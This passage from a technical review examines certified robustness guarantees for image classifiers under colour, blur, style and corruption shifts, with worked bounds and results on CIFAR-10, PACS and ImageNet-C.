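Colour shifts satisfy this because multiplying by 2^θ and then by 2^δ is multiplying by 2^(θ+δ). The proof then has four steps.

1. Take an image x and a shifted image x′ = T(x, θ). By composability, the random versions of x′ are also versions of x, with settings drawn from a distribution centred on θ instead of 0.
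2. If θ is short, the two distributions of settings overlap heavily. Let ψ be an increasing, concave function (one that flattens as it rises) such that the total variation distance between them is at most ψ of the length of θ. The chance of a correct answer can't differ between x and x′ by more than this.
3. Pair old images with new ones using the transport plan with the lowest average distance. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the two images in a pair share a label. The difference in accuracy between the two distributions is at most the average of ψ(d_T) over the pairs.
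4. For a concave function, the average of ψ is at most ψ of the average (Jensen's inequality). If W_1(P, Q) ≤ ε, the difference in accuracy is therefore at most ψ(ε).

So for every distribution Q within ε of P,

accuracy on Q ≥ accuracy on P − ψ(ε)

where both accuracies are those of the randomised classifier. Randomisation smooths out the error rate's jump at the decision boundary, and the network's own Lipschitz constant, which can be enormous, doesn't appear in the bound.

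### How much accuracy a colour shift can cost

If the random settings come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each colour,

ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2·σ) )

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, the argument is 0.177 and ψ is 0.197. A classifier that is 80% accurate on the old camera's images is then at least 60.3% accurate on the new camera's. The table gives the largest possible loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for other values.

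| | ε = 0.4 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.8 | 19.7 | 46.8 | 78.9 |
| σ = 2 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 38.3 |
| σ = 10 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The same formula holds for pixel noise and Euclidean pixel distance, but the orange tint has a Euclidean distance of 11.9. Even with σ = 1, which is as large as the whole range of pixel values, the bound would allow accuracy to fall by almost 100 percentage points.

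The bound is loosest when the shift is uneven. If a tenth of the images shift by 4 and the rest stay the same, the average is still 0.4, but step 3 of the proof limits the loss to 9.9 points at σ = 0.8. The theorem gives 19.7 because it also covers the case where every image shifts by 0.4.

To compute the certificate, a developer only has to estimate the randomised classifier's accuracy on the original distribution and subtract ψ(ε). Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, which took about 25 seconds per model. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so some must have appeared more than once with different random shifts. Strictly, the confidence level applies to accuracy on those images and not on the population they came from. Using 10,000 different test images would raise the allowance for sampling error from 0.3 to about one percentage point, so the repetition hardly changes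 the results.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues trained ResNet-110 networks on randomly shifted images and then certified them with further random shifts at test time. The hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. The brightness-saturation shift adds one constant to brightness and another to saturation, then rescales the result. Its distance is the sum of the two constants.

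| Shift | Random version of each image | Largest loss ψ(ε) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | bell curve, σ = 10 | erf(ε/28.3) | falls as ε grows |
| Colour | one colour channel chosen at random | 0 | 87.1% for every ε |
| Hue | rotation by any angle, all equally likely | 0 | 87.9% for every ε |
| Brightness and saturation | settings between 0 and 12, all equally likely | ε/12, up to 1 | falls as ε grows |

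The hue certificate doesn't depend on ε because a random hue rotation of a shifted image is also a random hue rotation of the original. Both images therefore have the same distribution of random versions. Choosing one colour channel at random, brightening it fully and blacking out the others has the same effect for colour shifts.

The colour certificate with σ = 10 works in much the same way. The largest of the three random multipliers is typically hundreds of times the second largest, so most random versions show little more than one channel. The classifier is robust to colour shifts mainly because it receives almost no information about colour balance.

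On CIFAR-10 this reduces accuracy fairly little. The certified figures of 87.1% and 87.9% also apply to unaltered images, on which Bennouna and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 was 90.6% accurate. That suggests a loss of about three points, although the networks differ. A classifier that had to tell red traffic lights from green ones would lose much more accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues also measured the accuracy of two networks without randomisation at test time, one trained normally and one trained on randomly shifted images. The randomised classifier's certified accuracy was often higher than the normal network's measured accuracy, so this proved minimum is clearly not vacuous. But much of the practical benefit seems to come from training on shifted images, because the certified accuracy was at best close to the second network's measured accuracy. These two accuracies were nearly equal for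 hue and reasonably close for small shifts of the other kinds.

Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy under random shifts, and they note that a deliberately chosen shift could lower it further. The certificate covers both kinds of shift. The team repeated the colour and brightness-saturation tests on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and found similar trends.

### Which corruptions fit

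These certificates need a value for ε, but the settings have a physical meaning, so they are easier to check than a pixel distance. A technician could photograph a grey card with the old and new cameras and compare the red, green and blue values. This works only if the difference between the cameras is a colour shift.

If the chosen transformation can't reach a positive fraction of the images, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. For example, a colour shift can't reach a colour-shifted photograph that also has one dead pixel. Strictly, it also can't reach almost all colour-shifted photographs stored in ordinary image files, because these files round each value to one of 256 levels.

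The proof can be extended to allow a few such images, though Kumar and colleagues don't do this. If a fraction ρ of the images change arbitrarily and the rest stay within an average budget of ε, accuracy falls by at most ψ(ε) + ρ. This covers occasional dead pixels, but not rounding, which affects every image.

The correct label must also stay the same, which it does not when rotating the hue turns a red light green. Some corruptions carry a similar risk. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), which tests vision-language models on corrupted images, leaves out zoom blur and motion blur because they may change a picture's meaning.

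Whether common corruptions satisfy additive composability depends on the details:

- **Brightness.** *RESBev* (2026), which tests driving systems on corrupted camera images, brightens them by multiplying every value by up to 2.2. The rescaling step in a colour shift cancels such a factor. If the camera cuts off values above its maximum, however, bright areas lose detail and the image leaves the family.
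- **Gaussian blur.** Blurring with a bell curve 3 pixels wide and then one 4 pixels wide is the same as blurring once with a width of 5. The squared widths add up, so the squared width can serve as the setting. If the classifier added a random squared width between 0 and b, ψ(ε) would be ε/b. Kumar and colleagues did not test this.
- **Defocus blur.** A lens out of focus spreads each point into a disc. Doing this twice gives a spot with soft edges, which isn't a larger disc, so the condition fails.
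- **Fog.** In the textbook scattering model, fog of density 0.3 followed by fog of density 1.2 is the same as fog of density 1.5. But the effect on each pixel depends on how far away the object is, which a photograph doesn't record. Real fog is also patchy, so a single density can't describe it.
- **Snow.** *RESBev* adds randomly placed flakes. The settings would have to include the position of every flake, and a density setting alone doesn't compose.
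- **JPEG compression.** Compression discards detail. Repeating it at the same quality changes little, whereas an additive setting would double.
- **Camera failure.** Blanking an image twice has the same effect as blanking it once, so this fails too. The allowance ρ handles it better.

Kumar and colleagues prove composability for the brightness-saturation shift only at settings of zero or more. The theorem can still cover darkening if brightening the darkened images would restore the originals, since the bound on the difference in accuracy is the same in both directions. It doesn't cover underexposed photographs that have lost shadow detail, because brightening can't restore that detail.

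Random pixel noise composes additively if each pixel value has its own setting, but the resulting bound is weak. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) includes noise in its corruption tests, and the mildest level has a standard deviation of 0.04, which moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.2 in Euclidean distance. If the classifier adds its own noise with σ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that accuracy falls by no more than 97 percentage points, because it covers any pattern of changes that size, including the most harmful.

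A developer who knows that the sensor noise is random can prove a much stronger guarantee. The sensor noise raises the total standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.5016. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two noise distributions is at most 0.125. If we ignore values cut off at the ends of the range, accuracy therefore falls by at most 12.5 percentage points. Treating a natural corruption as adversarial can thus lose most of a guarantee.

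The corruptions that don't fit can be serious in practice. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that one vision network's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 38.3% as fog went from its mildest to its most severe level.

### Certificates for more transformations

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, certify several corruptions that lack additive composability, including defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation. Their certificates are for single images, as in ordinary randomised smoothing. For bell-curve noise, *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the standard radius as

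r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is a lower bound on the leading class's average score over the noisy copies, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's average score, and Φ⁻¹ converts each bound into a position on a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. For Gaussian blur and other additive transformations, Hao and colleagues use the same formula but add noise to the transformation's settings instead of the pixels.

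For harder transformations, a second network is trained to imitate the corruption. It converts the settings and the image into two lists of numbers, adds them, and turns the sum into a corrupted image. The settings therefore enter by addition inside the network, even though the corruption doesn't compose. Extra noise at that point handles the part of the corruption that still isn't additive, and the larger this part is, the smaller the certified radius.

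The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly over a chosen range of severities.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97.7 | 82.5 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 91.0 | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Pixelation | 87.1 | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| Zoom blur | 93.9 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
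| Defocus blur | 89.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 |

These figures also guarantee accuracy across a distribution. If no image is blurred beyond the certified limit and labels don't change, accuracy under Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10 is at least 67.4%, ignoring sampling error. The guarantee covers a W_∞ neighbourhood, with distance measured by the blur setting. This limits the blur of every image, which is a stricter condition than Kumar and colleagues' average budget.

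The low figures for defocus blur come from the classifier rather than a loose bound. When Hao and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings on CIFAR-10, accuracy under defocus blur was 25.5%, just above the certified 25.0%. Across the seven transformations they attacked, the gap was at most 5.3 points. A better proof could therefore add only a few points, and larger gains would require a better classifier.

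The certificate depends on how well the second network imitates the real corruption. Hao and colleagues prove that a small imitation error shrinks the radius only slightly, and they correct their results for it. The proof requires a limit on that error for every image and severity in use, and tests on a sample can't establish such a limit. Training the second network also requires examples of the corruption at known severities. Hao and colleagues use snow to illustrate the problem, but their certified results don't include snow or fog.

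*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) extends certification to combinations of transformations, such as blur, translation and gamma correction (a non-linear change of brightness). It bounds how quickly a smoothed classifier's output can change as the transformations' settings change. The method requires the transformations to be resolvable, meaning that applying one twice must be equivalent to applying it once with some other settings. This is a weaker condition than additivity, but zoom blur and pixelation don't meet it.

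Some work from 2026 measures robustness to realistic changes instead of proving a worst-case guarantee. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces pixel noise with computer-generated views of the same scene from other angles, and reports higher accuracy on radar images under attack. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tests two networks on tissue images under natural corruptions. The networks scored 62.84% and 76.83% for robustness to brightness changes, although one of them was 90.68% accurate on clean images. Brightness is among the easier transformations to certify, so a hospital could in principle seek a proved bound for it.

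All the certificates described here require developers to specify the transformation, or at least have examples of it, before the shift occurs. Kumar and colleagues leave weather and perceptual changes to future work, and suggest learned transformations as a possible way to achieve domain generalisation.

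## Certified loss on unseen image domains

A developer can name the few settings of a colour shift or a blur in advance, but nobody can list the settings that turn a cartoon of a horse into a photograph of one. In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) therefore measure a shift by how far it moves the features a network computes from each image.

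### From pixels to features

Mehra and colleagues treat the network as an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called its representation, followed by a linear layer, which turns that list into a score for each class. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their representations if they have the same label, and infinite otherwise. The certificate covers every distribution of labelled representations within W_2 distance ε of the source data.

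Pixel distances between domains can be too large for a useful certificate, which is one reason to measure distance between representations instead. Many domain generalisation methods train the encoder to represent images from different source domains similarly, in the hope that it will do the same for a new domain. Pixel distance can't be used to check whether this worked. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees was about 95% accurate on digits rotated by 75 degrees. In pixel space, those digits were about five times as far from the training data as an adversary would need to move that data to make every prediction wrong, so a pixel-space certificate at that distance would have to allow for total failure.

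The worst loss is also easier to compute from representations, because the search then involves only the linear layer. Finding the most damaging image for a common type of deep network is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

The neighbourhood includes representations that no image would produce, so the certified loss may be too high. But when Mehra and colleagues searched over images of digits instead of representations, they found very similar worst-case losses.

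### The search for the worst loss

The Cert-DG algorithm solves the Wasserstein dual with squared distances by alternating between two steps. The first step moves a replacement z′ for each source point to increase the penalised loss, which is the loss at z′ minus λ times the squared distance from the source point. The second step raises λ if the average squared distance exceeds ε² and lowers it otherwise. Certifying a model at one distance with 1,000 points takes about a minute.

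The main experiments use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a large enough λ, the penalised loss has a single peak, which the search can find. A large ε requires a small λ, and the penalised loss may then have several peaks. Cert-DG's output is therefore, strictly speaking, an estimate, because the search can stop at a lower peak and report a loss below the true worst case.

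A proved bound takes almost no computation, although Mehra and colleagues don't use it. The final layer has one list of weights per class. Let K be the largest Euclidean distance between any two of these lists. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted average of differences between the lists, so it never exceeds K. The worst loss is therefore at most the source loss plus Kε.

### A unit of distance for each model

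Distances between representations have no natural scale. Doubling every number in the representation and halving the final layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles every distance.

Mehra and colleagues therefore use a standard attack to look for the nearest misclassified representation of each source point, and it succeeds on more than 95% of the data. They set the W_2 distance from the source data to these points to 1. If the final layer is linear, the search isn't necessary because the distance to the nearest misclassified representation can be calculated exactly. For each other class, the gap between its score and the correct class's score is divided by the distance between the two classes' weights, and the smallest result is the distance.

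This choice of unit limits the accuracy anyone can certify. At a normalised distance of 1, the adversary can make every prediction wrong. At a shorter distance s, it can move a fraction s² of the mass at each point to the nearest misclassified position, because the transport cost grows with the square of the distance. The certified error rate is therefore at least s² for every model. A hospital that needs a certified error rate of at most 12% can't get one for any shift beyond a normalised distance of 0.35, however good its model is.

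### From cartoons and sketches to paintings and photographs

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, which represented each image as 128 numbers, on the cartoons and sketches. They tested it on the paintings and photographs, and on copies of the cartoon and sketch test images with twelve types of corruption, such as noise, blur and reduced contrast, at increasing severity.

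The comparison covers four training methods. Wasserstein matching (WM) penalises the Wasserstein distance between the source domains' representations. G2DM and CDAN train the encoder to increase the errors of a second network that predicts which domain an image came from. VREX penalises differences in loss between the source domains.

Accuracy generally fell as a domain's distance from the source data grew, but distance predicted accuracy on individual domains poorly. For G2DM, accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% at the same normalised distance of 1.2. G2DM classified 75.68% of the paintings and 89.64% of the photographs correctly, although the two domains lie at similar distances.

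The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the measured and certified cross-entropy losses. The certified loss is the worst loss found at the domain's distance, which depends on the model. Mehra and colleagues add the DR-DG training method to the others, and the table shows results for its largest radius.

| Training method | Art: accuracy | Art: measured loss | Art: certified loss | Photo: accuracy | Photo: measured loss | Photo: certified loss |
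|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM | 73.24 | 0.82 | 2.63 | 91.55 | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| WM with DR-DG | 74.23 | 0.88 | 1.53 | 89.41 | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| G2DM | 75.68 | 1.16 | 11.57 | 89.64 | 0.45 | 11.23 |
| G2DM with DR-DG | 70.65 | 1.05 | 8.26 | 85.74 | 0.50 | 8.29 |

A model that ignored the image and gave each of the seven classes the same probability would have a loss of ln 7, or 1.95, on every domain. Without DR-DG, both methods have certified losses above that. G2DM's certified loss on paintings corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about one in 100,000.

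None of these figures gives a useful bound on the error rate. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most a half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the certified loss divided by 0.69. This bound is more than 100% for every entry in the table. The accuracy certificate also gives no useful bound at a distance of 1.2, because the adversary needs a distance of only 1 to cause total failure.

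Mehra and colleagues conclude from the gap between certified and measured loss that a few benchmark domains are a poor test of generalisation, since some distributions at the same distance give much higher loss. But the worst distribution may not resemble any real domain. Most of the allowed shift can go to the points that raise the loss most, whereas a change of style isn't chosen to cause errors. The variation in measured accuracy is better evidence for their conclusion, because it comes from actual images.

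### What DR-DG changes

For each batch, DR-DG searches for damaging representations within a chosen radius, as Cert-DG does, then trains the network on them while also applying the original method's loss. Developers set the radius as a fraction of the normalised unit, up to 0.75 in the PACS experiments. On PACS, the method adds about three seconds to each pass through the data.

Mehra and colleagues report results for WM and G2DM with three radii each, on paintings, photographs and digits rotated by 30 and 45 degrees. Certified loss fell in all 24 combinations, but accuracy rose in only one, WM on paintings with the largest radius. At that radius, WM's accuracy on digits rotated by 45 degrees fell from 65.59% to 54.46%.

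Part of the fall in certified loss may come from a shorter distance to the source data. Training with DR-DG moved the representations of corrupted images closer to that data. If it did the same for paintings, the certificate would apply at a shorter distance and give a lower loss, even if the worst loss at each distance had not changed. The worst loss also fell at most distances, so DR-DG does improve what it was designed to improve, but the measured accuracies give little sign that this improvement helps on new styles.

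### The distance to a domain nobody has seen

Cert-DG gives a worst-case loss for every distance, but a user also has to know how far away the new domain is. Measuring that distance requires images from the domain and, because changing a label counts as an infinite distance, their labels too. A user who has both can measure the accuracy directly. If the new domain has different class proportions, its distance is infinite and the certificate doesn't apply.

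An engineer can sometimes use a scanner's specifications to bound the change in its pixel values, but the specifications alone don't bound the change in the encoder's 128 learned features. That also requires a bound on how much the encoder can amplify a change in pixels. Mehra and colleagues avoided the problem of bounding a deep network by starting from representations.

The distance also depends on which features the encoder keeps. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, in equal numbers. The encoder records only the background, with grass as 0 and sand as 1, and the classifier puts its threshold at 0.5. In a new domain with the backgrounds swapped, every prediction is wrong. The distance between the two domains is still zero if it ignores labels, because their representations are identically distributed. If the distance includes labels, each animal's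 representation has to move by 1, which is a normalised distance of 2.

The certificate remains true here because it gives no guarantee at a distance of 2. But a developer with only unlabelled images would measure a distance of zero and might think the model is safe. A short distance is weak evidence that a model will generalise, because an encoder can bring domains together by discarding the features that matter. In the extreme case, it maps every image to the same point.

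### A neighbourhood for each class

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the differences between source domains to choose the radius. Its method, WDRDG, builds a separate W_2 neighbourhood for each class, because dogs may vary more between styles than guitars do. The centre is a barycentre, a kind of average of the class's distributions in the source domains, and the radius is the distance from it to the furthest of those distributions.

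All the source domains then lie inside the neighbourhood by construction, but a new one may not. If domains were drawn at random and the centre were fixed in advance, then with three source domains, the new one would have a one in four chance of being the furthest from the centre, and so outside the neighbourhood. That is the chance for a single class. PACS has seven classes, so the chance that at least one falls outside can be higher.

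The neighbourhoods can also be too large. For every pair of classes in VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, the radii of the two neighbourhoods added up to more than the distance between their centres, so the adversary could make the classes indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues prevent this by requiring the worst-case distributions of any two classes to stay at least a chosen distance apart. This makes training possible but excludes the hardest cases, in which two classes look alike.

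Their theorem for two classes uses a different argument:

error on new domain ≤ error on centre + 2K · W_1(centre, new domain) + best joint error

Here K is the Lipschitz constant of the prediction function. The last term, the joint error, is the lowest total error that any equally smooth function can achieve on the two domains. The radii of the neighbourhoods don't appear in the bound, so it doesn't depend on whether the new domain lies inside them. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate W_1, but estimating the joint error requires labels. In the example of cows and camels, W_1 is zero and the joint error is 100%, because any function that is right about one domain is wrong about the other.

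WDRDG also adjusts its predictions using unlabelled images from the new domain, so it is not strictly domain generalisation. With 15 training images per class from each source domain, this step raised average accuracy on PACS from 42.4% to 48.7%, and accuracy on sketches from 25.1% to 46.2%. Much of the method's success on unfamiliar styles therefore depends on access to unlabelled images in those styles before it makes predictions.

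### Treating domains as random draws

In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) bound the model's average loss over new domains instead of its loss on the worst one. They assume that the source domains are independent draws from a distribution over domains, and that new domains come from the same distribution. They regard unrestricted domain generalisation as infeasible, so they also require every domain to be sufficiently close to a common reference distribution.

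The margin for error in the bound shrinks as the number of source domains grows. It is also smaller if the encoder brings domains closer to the reference distribution, or if the representation space has greater positive curvature, as a smaller sphere does.

Benchmarks have too few domains for this kind of argument. For a fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 150 random domains to estimate the average loss to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With three domains, the margin is 0.71. Benchmark designers also choose the styles deliberately, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so it is unclear what distribution these would be random draws from.

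In experiments on three benchmarks, including PACS, greater curvature usually reduced the difference between the error on the new domain and the average training error, but photographs were an exception. A smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate model, since it can also come from a higher training error.

### New styles made from old ones

*Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Wasserstein neighbourhood to create styles for training. The method starts from CLIP, a model pre-trained on a large collection of images paired with text. It keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns prompts, which are extra inputs that steer the model towards the task.

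One part of the method, called WERA, treats the mean and variance of each feature in an early layer as the image's style. It restyles each training image by mixing in the styles of other images from the same batch. It takes ten gradient steps to search for the mixture that raises the loss most, with a penalty for moving too far from the original features. The model then trains on both the original and restyled versions.

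According to the paper's first theorem, this process finds the worst distribution in a W_1 neighbourhood of the source sample, with a radius equal to the distance it moved. The second theorem extends the bound to the population the sample came from by adding a term for sampling error. Cheng and colleagues say their analysis guarantees generalisation to unseen target domains, but neither theorem shows that a target domain lies within the radius. Liu and colleagues did not show this either when they extended their certificate to domain generalisation.

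The theorems also assume that the search finds the worst distribution in the whole neighbourhood, but WERA searches only among mixtures of styles already in the batch. If all the training images are photographs, mixing their means and variances is unlikely to turn one into a line drawing.

On PACS, with each style in turn as the unseen domain, the full method averaged 97.80% accuracy, compared with 96.20% for CLIP alone. Most of the accuracy on PACS thus comes from CLIP, which had probably seen many sketches and paintings during pre-training. An earlier version of the method without WERA reached 97.45% on PACS. Across five benchmarks, the full method raised that version's average from 77.83% to 78.73%.

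### Hellinger certificates for reweighted data

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, certify a model without looking inside it. They measure shifts by the Hellinger distance h, which for discrete data satisfies

h² = 1 − sum over z of √(P(z)·Q(z))

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they share no points. For a model with an error rate of e on the old distribution, their bound simplifies to

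worst error rate = sin²( arcsin √e + arccos(1 − h²) )

until it reaches 100%, at h² = 1 − √e.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and h determines the angle between the vectors for P and Q. The error rate is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies on misclassified inputs. A shift rotates the vector, and the worst shift rotates it directly towards the misclassified inputs. Weber and colleagues use the mean and variance of the loss in a similar way for other bounded losses.

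The only information the formula needs about the model is its error rate, so no one has to bound the model's Lipschitz constant or search for damaging inputs. A developer can estimate the error rate on held-out data and add a margin for sampling error. Weber and colleagues applied the method to networks as large as EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier for ImageNet, and reported the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind on that dataset.

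The table applies the formula to a model with a 10% error rate, for shifts of the same sizes as the three in the two-point example.

| Shift | Hellinger distance | Certified error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting from 50:50 to 30:70 | 0.145 | 25% |
| A faulty tenth | 0.227 | 36% |
| Drift of every point by 0.1 | 1 | 100% |

The certificate suits a hospital that expects more elderly patients or a higher share of ill ones. If only the shares of healthy and ill patients change, the hospital can calculate h from the old and new shares. It can get a tighter bound by measuring each group's error rate separately. If the groups are equal in size and the overall error rate is 10%, neither group's error rate can exceed 20%, so a change to 30:70 can raise the overall rate to at most 14%. The Hellinger bound of 25% is higher because it also allows the mix of cases within each group to change.

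When a tenth of the data is faulty, limiting the fraction of data that can change would give a bound of 20% on the loss instead of 36%. The Hellinger neighbourhood that contains this fault also contains more damaging changes in how the data are weighted.

The guarantee does not cover new image styles. No image is both a photograph and a sketch, for example, so the Hellinger distance between those two domains is 1, the maximum.

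## Experiments on corrupted images

Fog, blur and sensor noise don't change the subject or style of a photograph, so these guarantees should apply better to them than to a change from photographs to sketches. Researchers usually test robustness to such corruptions on the benchmarks ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

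### The benchmarks and the score

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. That gives 75 corrupted copies of the set.

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

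CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions that weren't in its training data.

For each type of corruption, the ImageNet-C score divides the sum of a network's error rates at the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these 15 ratios, in per cent. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its error rate on clean images was also much lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, ResNets did no better than AlexNet and possibly a little worse. Work on CIFAR-10-C usually reports plain accuracy, averaged over all types and severities. Both scores average over 75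 particular distributions, so they don't measure the worst case that a certificate bounds.

The choice of corruptions also affects the score. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C can differ by more than 40 points between two corruptions of the same nominal severity. At the lowest severity, most baseline networks get about 95% right. Hu and colleagues therefore reset the severities so that a ResNet-18 averages about 86% accuracy at the first level and 52% at the fifth.

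### How far the corruptions move an image

Suppose a camera setting raises every pixel value in every CIFAR image by 0.1. That is 25.5/255, about three times the budget of 8/255 that Liu and colleagues and many others use in training. Each image moves a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. If no values are cut off at the maximum, the average image also moves by 5.5, so no transport plan can have a shorter average distance, and W_1 is about 5.5.

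Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the average Euclidean distance between clean and corrupted images for all of CIFAR-10-C. The table shows nine of the 15 corruption types.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 1.61 | 2.98 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 1.97 | 3.04 |
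| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.07 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 4.31 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 6.85 | 12.95 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 6.71 | 9.51 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 7.18 | 10.20 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 11.39 | 10.26 |
| Elastic stretching | 7.37 | 6.11 | 4.76 |

If every value in an image changes by at most 8/255, the image moves by at most 1.74 in Euclidean distance. The average distance is larger than that in 69 of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, so at least some images in each of these must exceed the 8/255 budget. Images in the other six may exceed it too, since a slight blur can change a few pixels along an edge by a large amount.

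Certificates based on Euclidean distance don't reach much further. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 61% at a radius of 0.25, 25% at 1 and 11% at 2. Giving every image the same label would achieve 10% at any radius, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The certificate is barely better than that at a radius of 2, where the milder corruptions begin. Only the mildest defocus blur has an average size below 1.

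On ImageNet, the same paper certifies 10% accuracy at a radius of 3.5, but brightening a 224-by-224 image by 0.1 moves it by 38.8. One obstacle to larger radii is that a finite number of noisy copies can't prove that the leading class always wins. In the ImageNet experiments in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), this capped the radius at about 0.95. Adding more noise raises the cap but lowers accuracy.

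More recent certificates reach higher accuracy, but their radii can still be tiny compared with the change a corruption makes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies 75.7% to 77.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, running on two small low-power computers. That radius limits the total size of the changes to an image's 3,072 values. The mildest Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.04, changes them by a total of about 98.

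Predictions on images that are already corrupted can also be certified. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reported average certified radii between 0.27 and 0.49 on CIFAR-10-C for five earlier training methods, depending on the method and the severity of the corruption. Such a radius means that a foggy image could change slightly more without changing the prediction, but it doesn't bound the damage done by the fog.

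An LP_ε neighbourhood suits occasional fog, but it can't cover these corruptions because the benchmark corrupts every test image, so ρ would have to be 1. The certificates for colour, brightness and blur settings avoid this problem because they don't measure distance in pixels.

These results don't contradict the certificates, because a certificate with a radius of 0.5 doesn't cover fog at a distance of 7. The network may classify foggy images well or badly, and Euclidean distance is a poor predictor of which. Averaged over severities, Kireev and colleagues' ordinary network was 93.3% accurate on brightened images and 47.1% accurate on images with Gaussian noise, although brightening moves the images further. For elastic stretching, the distance shrinks as the severity rises. They found that LPIPS, a distance between network features, followed the error rate more closely than Euclidean distance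 did for every category of corruption except noise.

### Why protection at a small radius can help against large noise

Training a network against tiny changes might also improve its performance on large ones. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric reason to expect this for random noise.

Take a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, and an image at distance r from it. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and this part has a standard deviation of σ however many pixels there are. The error rate under noise is therefore

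error rate = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. With σ = 0.1 and r = 0.23, the error rate is 1%. On a CIFAR image this noise has a total length of about 5.5, more than 20 times r, but almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary. Doubling r to 0.46 cuts the error rate to about two in a million. A small gain in adversarial robustness can thus remove nearly all errors under much larger random noise.

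Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that causes 1% errors, then used a gradient search for the nearest misclassified image. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. By the formula, the nearest such error should be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any kind of error found another at 0.024, so the flat boundary is only an approximation.

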